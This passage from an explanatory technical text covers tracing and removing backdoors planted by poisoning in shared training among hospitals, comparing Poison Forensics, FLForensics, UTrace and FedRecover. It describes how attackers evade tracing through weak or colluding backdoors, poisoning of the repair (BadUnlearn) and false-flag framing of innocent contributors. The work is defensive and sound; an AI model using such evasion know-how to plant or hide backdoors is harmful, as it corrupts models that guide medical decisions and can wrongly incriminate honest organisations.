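*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) traces a model's mistake back to the training examples that caused it. The method needs the whole training set and one input that triggered the attack. It sorts the examples into two clusters according to how each would change the parameters, then trains the model further to roughly remove one cluster's influence. If the model is still at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, that cluster is benign and the investigator discards it. Repeating this leaves only the poisoned examples.

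In one test, the loss on the wrong answer started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 when it unlearned the poisoned one. Across nine combinations of attack and data set, the method found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

The method looks for groups of examples because a single poisoned example usually has little effect. Influence functions, an older technique that estimates the effect of each example separately, achieved less than 69% precision and recall on a CIFAR-10 backdoor.

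The first round of forgetting can also show whether poisoning caused the mistake. If forgetting either cluster weakens the wrong answer, Shan and colleagues treat the mistake as an ordinary error or an attack on the input alone. This check gave no false alarms in their tests.

Hospitals cannot hand over all their records for such a search, but an investigator can work with their logged updates instead.

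### Tracing poisoned updates

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, introduced FLForensics, which needs only saved base models and updates. (The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.) Let x be the input that sets off the backdoor and y the wrong answer. The score of contributor k is

sₖ = − Σₜ ∇L(wₜ; x, y) · Δₖ,ₜ

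where Δₖ,ₜ is its update in round t, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The score estimates how much the contributor's updates lowered the loss on the wrong answer.

Relying on this score alone can lead to blaming an honest contributor with specialised data. For example, a hospital with many genuine cases of a disease pushes the model towards that diagnosis for all inputs, including the attacker's. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, using an unrelated input with the same label. This input can be random noise.

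For example, suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (2, −1) for the attacker's input and (0, −2) for the unrelated one.

| Contributor | Update | Score on attacker's input | Score on unrelated input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | (−0.4, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Honest specialist | (−0.1, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Another honest hospital | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The attacker and the specialist have the same first score, but only the specialist has a high second score. FLForensics groups contributors with similar pairs of scores and flags the groups whose first score is positive and whose second is low by comparison.

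Jia and colleagues tested three attacks on five data sets, mostly with 100 contributors, 20 of them malicious. FLForensics flagged no honest contributors in 12 of the 15 tests and between 2.5% and 3.8% of them in the other three. With the first score alone, it usually flagged 10 to 16% of honest contributors.

The twenty organisations could apply this method to their existing records if they had not used secure aggregation. Reading 20 TB of updates at 1 GB per second would take under six hours. But Jia and colleagues tested only small image and text classifiers, and always with at least 10% malicious contributors, while a single attacker among the twenty would be only 5%.

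Even a low rate of false accusation matters in a group this small. At a rate of 3.8%, an investigation would wrongly flag an average of 0.7 of the nineteen honest organisations. If it also caught the attacker 90% of the time, more than 40% of flagged organisations would be innocent.

FLForensics can make more errors when the backdoor barely works. With a trigger of 2 × 2 pixels, the attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, and FLForensics missed every attacker and flagged 12.5% of the honest contributors. Some attackers also escaped with a more effective backdoor. When attackers poisoned each round with a probability of 20%, the backdoor worked 20% of the time and 35% of them escaped. A backdoor with that success rate could do serious harm in a hospital, so the results do not fully support Jia and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can escape only by making its attack ineffective.

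### Poison spread over several contributors

Investigators can also remove one contributor's influence at a time and see whether the wrong answer disappears. This fails when two contributors supply the same poison. Either one's share may be enough to keep the backdoor working after the other's is removed, so both appear innocent.

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by measuring how similar each training example's gradient is to that of the misclassified input, so an example's score does not fall when someone else holds a copy. It averages only each data owner's highest scores (32 in the main tests), so that thousands of clean examples cannot dilute the effect of a few poisoned ones.

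UTrace is for training in which several servers compute jointly on data that none of them can see. The servers save compressed gradients during training, so an owner can later delete its data without preventing an investigation. This preparation took 374 hours for a small image model, even under the weaker of two security assumptions, but each later trace took less than a minute on a fast local network.

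The next table compares the methods. The first two rows use results from Jia and colleagues' tests, and the others use results from Rose and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests of four standard attacks. The two groups used different attacks, so the ranges are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Honest contributors flagged | Malicious contributors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics, adapted to shared training | 0 to 37.5% | 0 to 50% |
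| FLForensics | 0 to 3.8% | 0 to 12.5% |
| Removing one owner at a time | 0 to 2.5% | 0 to 100% |
| UTrace | 0 to 0.1% | 0.2 to 100% |

UTrace makes few false accusations because it sets a strict threshold, using ordinary mistakes by clean models. For a simple backdoor, it still caught 99.8% of lone attackers and 95.5% when there were four. Against two attacks that alter images almost invisibly and leave their labels correct, it caught only 35% and 50% of lone attackers, and almost none when four worked together.

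In one of those attacks, the owner with the highest score was always malicious, even when its score was too low to support an accusation. An investigator can therefore use a ranking to decide whom to examine first, even if the ranking is too weak to justify a penalty.

### Confirming the suspicion

If the attack happened in a single round, the investigator can easily confirm it by averaging the other nineteen stored updates, adding the result to the base model and testing the phrase. A slow attack changes too little in any one round for this to work, so the organisations have to repeat the training without the suspect.

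Testing every possible group of suspects among twenty organisations would take about a million (2²⁰) training runs. Leaving out several of the highest-ranked organisations together is more practical. If the behaviour disappears, the investigator can restore them one at a time.

Repeating the training can also make an innocent organisation look guilty. If the real attacker is still among the nineteen, it only has to train honestly this time, and the backdoor will disappear while the wrong organisation is excluded. To prevent this, every organisation should use the data and batch order it originally committed to, and an auditor should replay a random sample of the work. The organisations also need a comparison run that leaves out one that nobody suspects. If the backdoor disappears there too, its absence from the first run is only weak evidence against the suspect.

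For an update poisoner, a replay audit of its own updates may provide more direct evidence than an influence score.

### Returning to an earlier model

Suppose the culprit's first poisoned update came just after round 300. The organisations can restore the model from the end of that round and repeat the remaining 200 rounds without the culprit:

200 rounds × 19 contributors × 50 steps = 190,000 local steps

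Repeating the rounds takes nearly three days at 20 minutes per round. The repeated rounds would be numbered 501 to 700. The nineteen contributors would also have to restore or reset their optimiser states, because their later states came from training on a poisoned model.

This repair removes everything the culprit did after round 300, including any undiscovered backdoors. But it works only if the model from round 300 is clean. If the organisations do not know when the attack began, they have to restart from the beginning, which takes 475,000 steps.

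They cannot avoid this work by averaging the nineteen honest organisations' old updates again. The organisations computed those updates from base models that the culprit had already influenced, so the updates do not fit the repaired models. In *FedRecover*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried this from the start of training, and the resulting models did little better than random guessing.

FedRecover corrects the old updates instead. Let w̄ₜ be the old base model in round t, ŵₜ the repaired one, and ḡₖ,ₜ the gradient that contributor k sent originally. The coordinator estimates the gradient that this contributor would send now as

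ĝₖ,ₜ = ḡₖ,ₜ + H (ŵₜ − w̄ₜ)

Here H describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. For a billion parameters, H would have a billion rows and columns, so the coordinator never writes it out. Instead, the coordinator approximates the product from a few earlier rounds for which it has both the old gradient and a newly computed one.

Estimation errors build up, so contributors compute real gradients in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, in the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. In a test on handwritten digits with 40 malicious contributors out of 100, FedRecover reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1%. The repaired model had the same 7% error rate as one retrained from scratch, and the contributors did 88% less work.

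| Repair of the example run | Local steps | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the beginning | 475,000 | Identifying the culprit |
| Repeat from round 300 | 190,000 | Also knowing that the model from round 300 is clean |
| FedRecover from the beginning | about 69,000 | Accurate estimates and all the old updates |
| FedRecover from round 300 | about 40,000 | All of the above |

The FedRecover rows use its standard schedule and assume that no estimates look abnormal. These figures are optimistic for the twenty organisations because Cao and colleagues estimated single gradients for small networks, whereas an update in the example combines 50 local steps on a model with a billion parameters. Their mathematical guarantee also assumes a strongly convex loss, which language models do not have.

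FedRecover generally matched full retraining even when it mistakenly excluded up to half of the honest contributors. With plain averaging, it did worse than retraining when at least 40% of the attackers were left in. These tests had many contributors with similar data. Wrongly excluding a contributor with unusual data, such as the only children's hospital, could harm the model more and would also be unfair to the hospital.

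### Faster repairs and attacks on them

Fine-tuning on clean data is simpler if the coordinator has enough of it. For handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover, and the results were much worse when those examples did not resemble the full training data.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, store much less, keeping a short window of the culprits' updates. They use a substitute data set to work out changes that cancel the effect of those updates. A few rounds of these changes, followed by honest fine-tuning, reduced attack success to near zero on three data sets. They report accuracy comparable to full retraining in far fewer rounds. The coordinator would have to keep that window for every contributor, because nobody knows in advance who the culprits will be.

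An attacker who escapes detection can also poison the repair. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) presents BadUnlearn, an attack in which malicious contributors send crafted updates while the coordinator tries to remove earlier ones. The paper's proposed defence, UnlearnGuard, uses stored models and updates to estimate what contributors should send during the repair.

A low attack success rate after a shortcut repair shows only that the known trigger no longer works, and the culprit may have planted another. For a model that will guide medical decisions, the twenty organisations should prefer the three-day retraining from a clean model and use a faster method only to keep a service running in the meantime.

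### What a signature proves in a dispute

If the investigation leads to one organisation's signed update, that organisation cannot plausibly claim that the coordinator invented it. But the signature does not show who used the key or why.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The organisation crafted the update | Replaying its declared training gives a different result, and its own systems produced the signed file |
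| Someone stole the key | The organisation's own records show a different update for that round, or none, and access logs show an intrusion |
| A supplier provided poisoned data | Replay reproduces the update, and the harmful examples share a source in the data manifest |
| The software was faulty | The same version produces the same error on other machines |
| Several contributions were harmful only together | Removing the group removes the behaviour, but no member's contribution is enough to cause it |

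An organisation that poisoned its own data can look exactly like one that a supplier deceived. Replay succeeds in both cases, and the manifest shows only the source the organisation declared. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the training run, such as the supplier's copy of the data or staff emails.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when several contributors share it. If ten organisations each downloaded 25 documents from the same manipulated website, together they would hold the 250 that were enough to poison a model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Each would hold well below the 100 that failed. Blaming the organisation with the highest score would make little sense when all ten made the same mistake.

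Someone may also try to frame an innocent organisation. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which an attacker crafts an input that makes the tracing method point to an innocent data provider. They conclude that blame requires reliable provenance records and confirmation by a person. Rose and colleagues warn that a user could report made-up errors to incriminate a data owner, and suggest cryptographic commitments as protection. The investigator should therefore reproduce the error on the committed model before tracing it.

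### A fair procedure

The organisations should agree on a procedure before training, while nobody knows who will need its protection. It could work like this:

1. An investigator independent of the coordinator and the contributors runs the tracing software, with thresholds fixed in advance.
2. The accused organisation receives the input, the relevant log entries, the software and everyone's scores, with the other names removed.
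3. The coordinator may suspend the organisation's updates during the investigation, but does not announce its name or impose a penalty.
4. The organisation has a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to reply. It can request a replay on its own premises, with a referee if the results differ.
5. A panel decides three matters separately: whether the organisation sent the update, whether the update caused the harm, and whether the organisation acted deliberately or carelessly.
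6. The organisation can appeal to people who did not take part in the first decision. The log records the outcome, including any correction.

The penalty should depend on the panel's findings. An organisation that a supplier deceived can remove the bad data and return, while one that deliberately planted a backdoor should be permanently excluded. Removing a harmful update from the model requires much less certainty than punishing its sender, so the repair can begin before the panel decides.

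### Whether accountability deters attackers

Shan and colleagues argue that tracing can be a strong deterrent because an investigator needs to succeed only once to hold an attacker responsible, whereas a defence has to stop every attack. Their experiments do not test this claim because the attackers were programs that attacked regardless of the risk, as in the tests of FLForensics and UTrace. Testing deterrence would require people who could choose whether to attack, some of whom faced a real chance of being identified and suffering a loss.

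Signed records could plausibly deter known partners from poisoning a shared model. A hospital that did so deliberately could lose its place in the project, face a contract claim and damage its reputation, and signed records make these consequences more likely. The prospect of an investigation also gives honest hospitals a reason to check their suppliers and protect their keys.

The deterrent is much weaker for an outsider who breaks into a hospital's systems, because the hospital faces the accusation. A reliable signature on the poisoned update may even help an attacker who wants to harm that hospital. Frequent false accusations could also keep out small organisations, which may not be able to afford a long dispute.

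Anonymous contributors have little to lose except their deposits and future payments. If the run returns deposits after round 500 and someone finds a backdoor two years later, tracing the backdoor to a key recovers nothing. Holding deposits longer would increase the risk for attackers but also tie up honest contributors' money.
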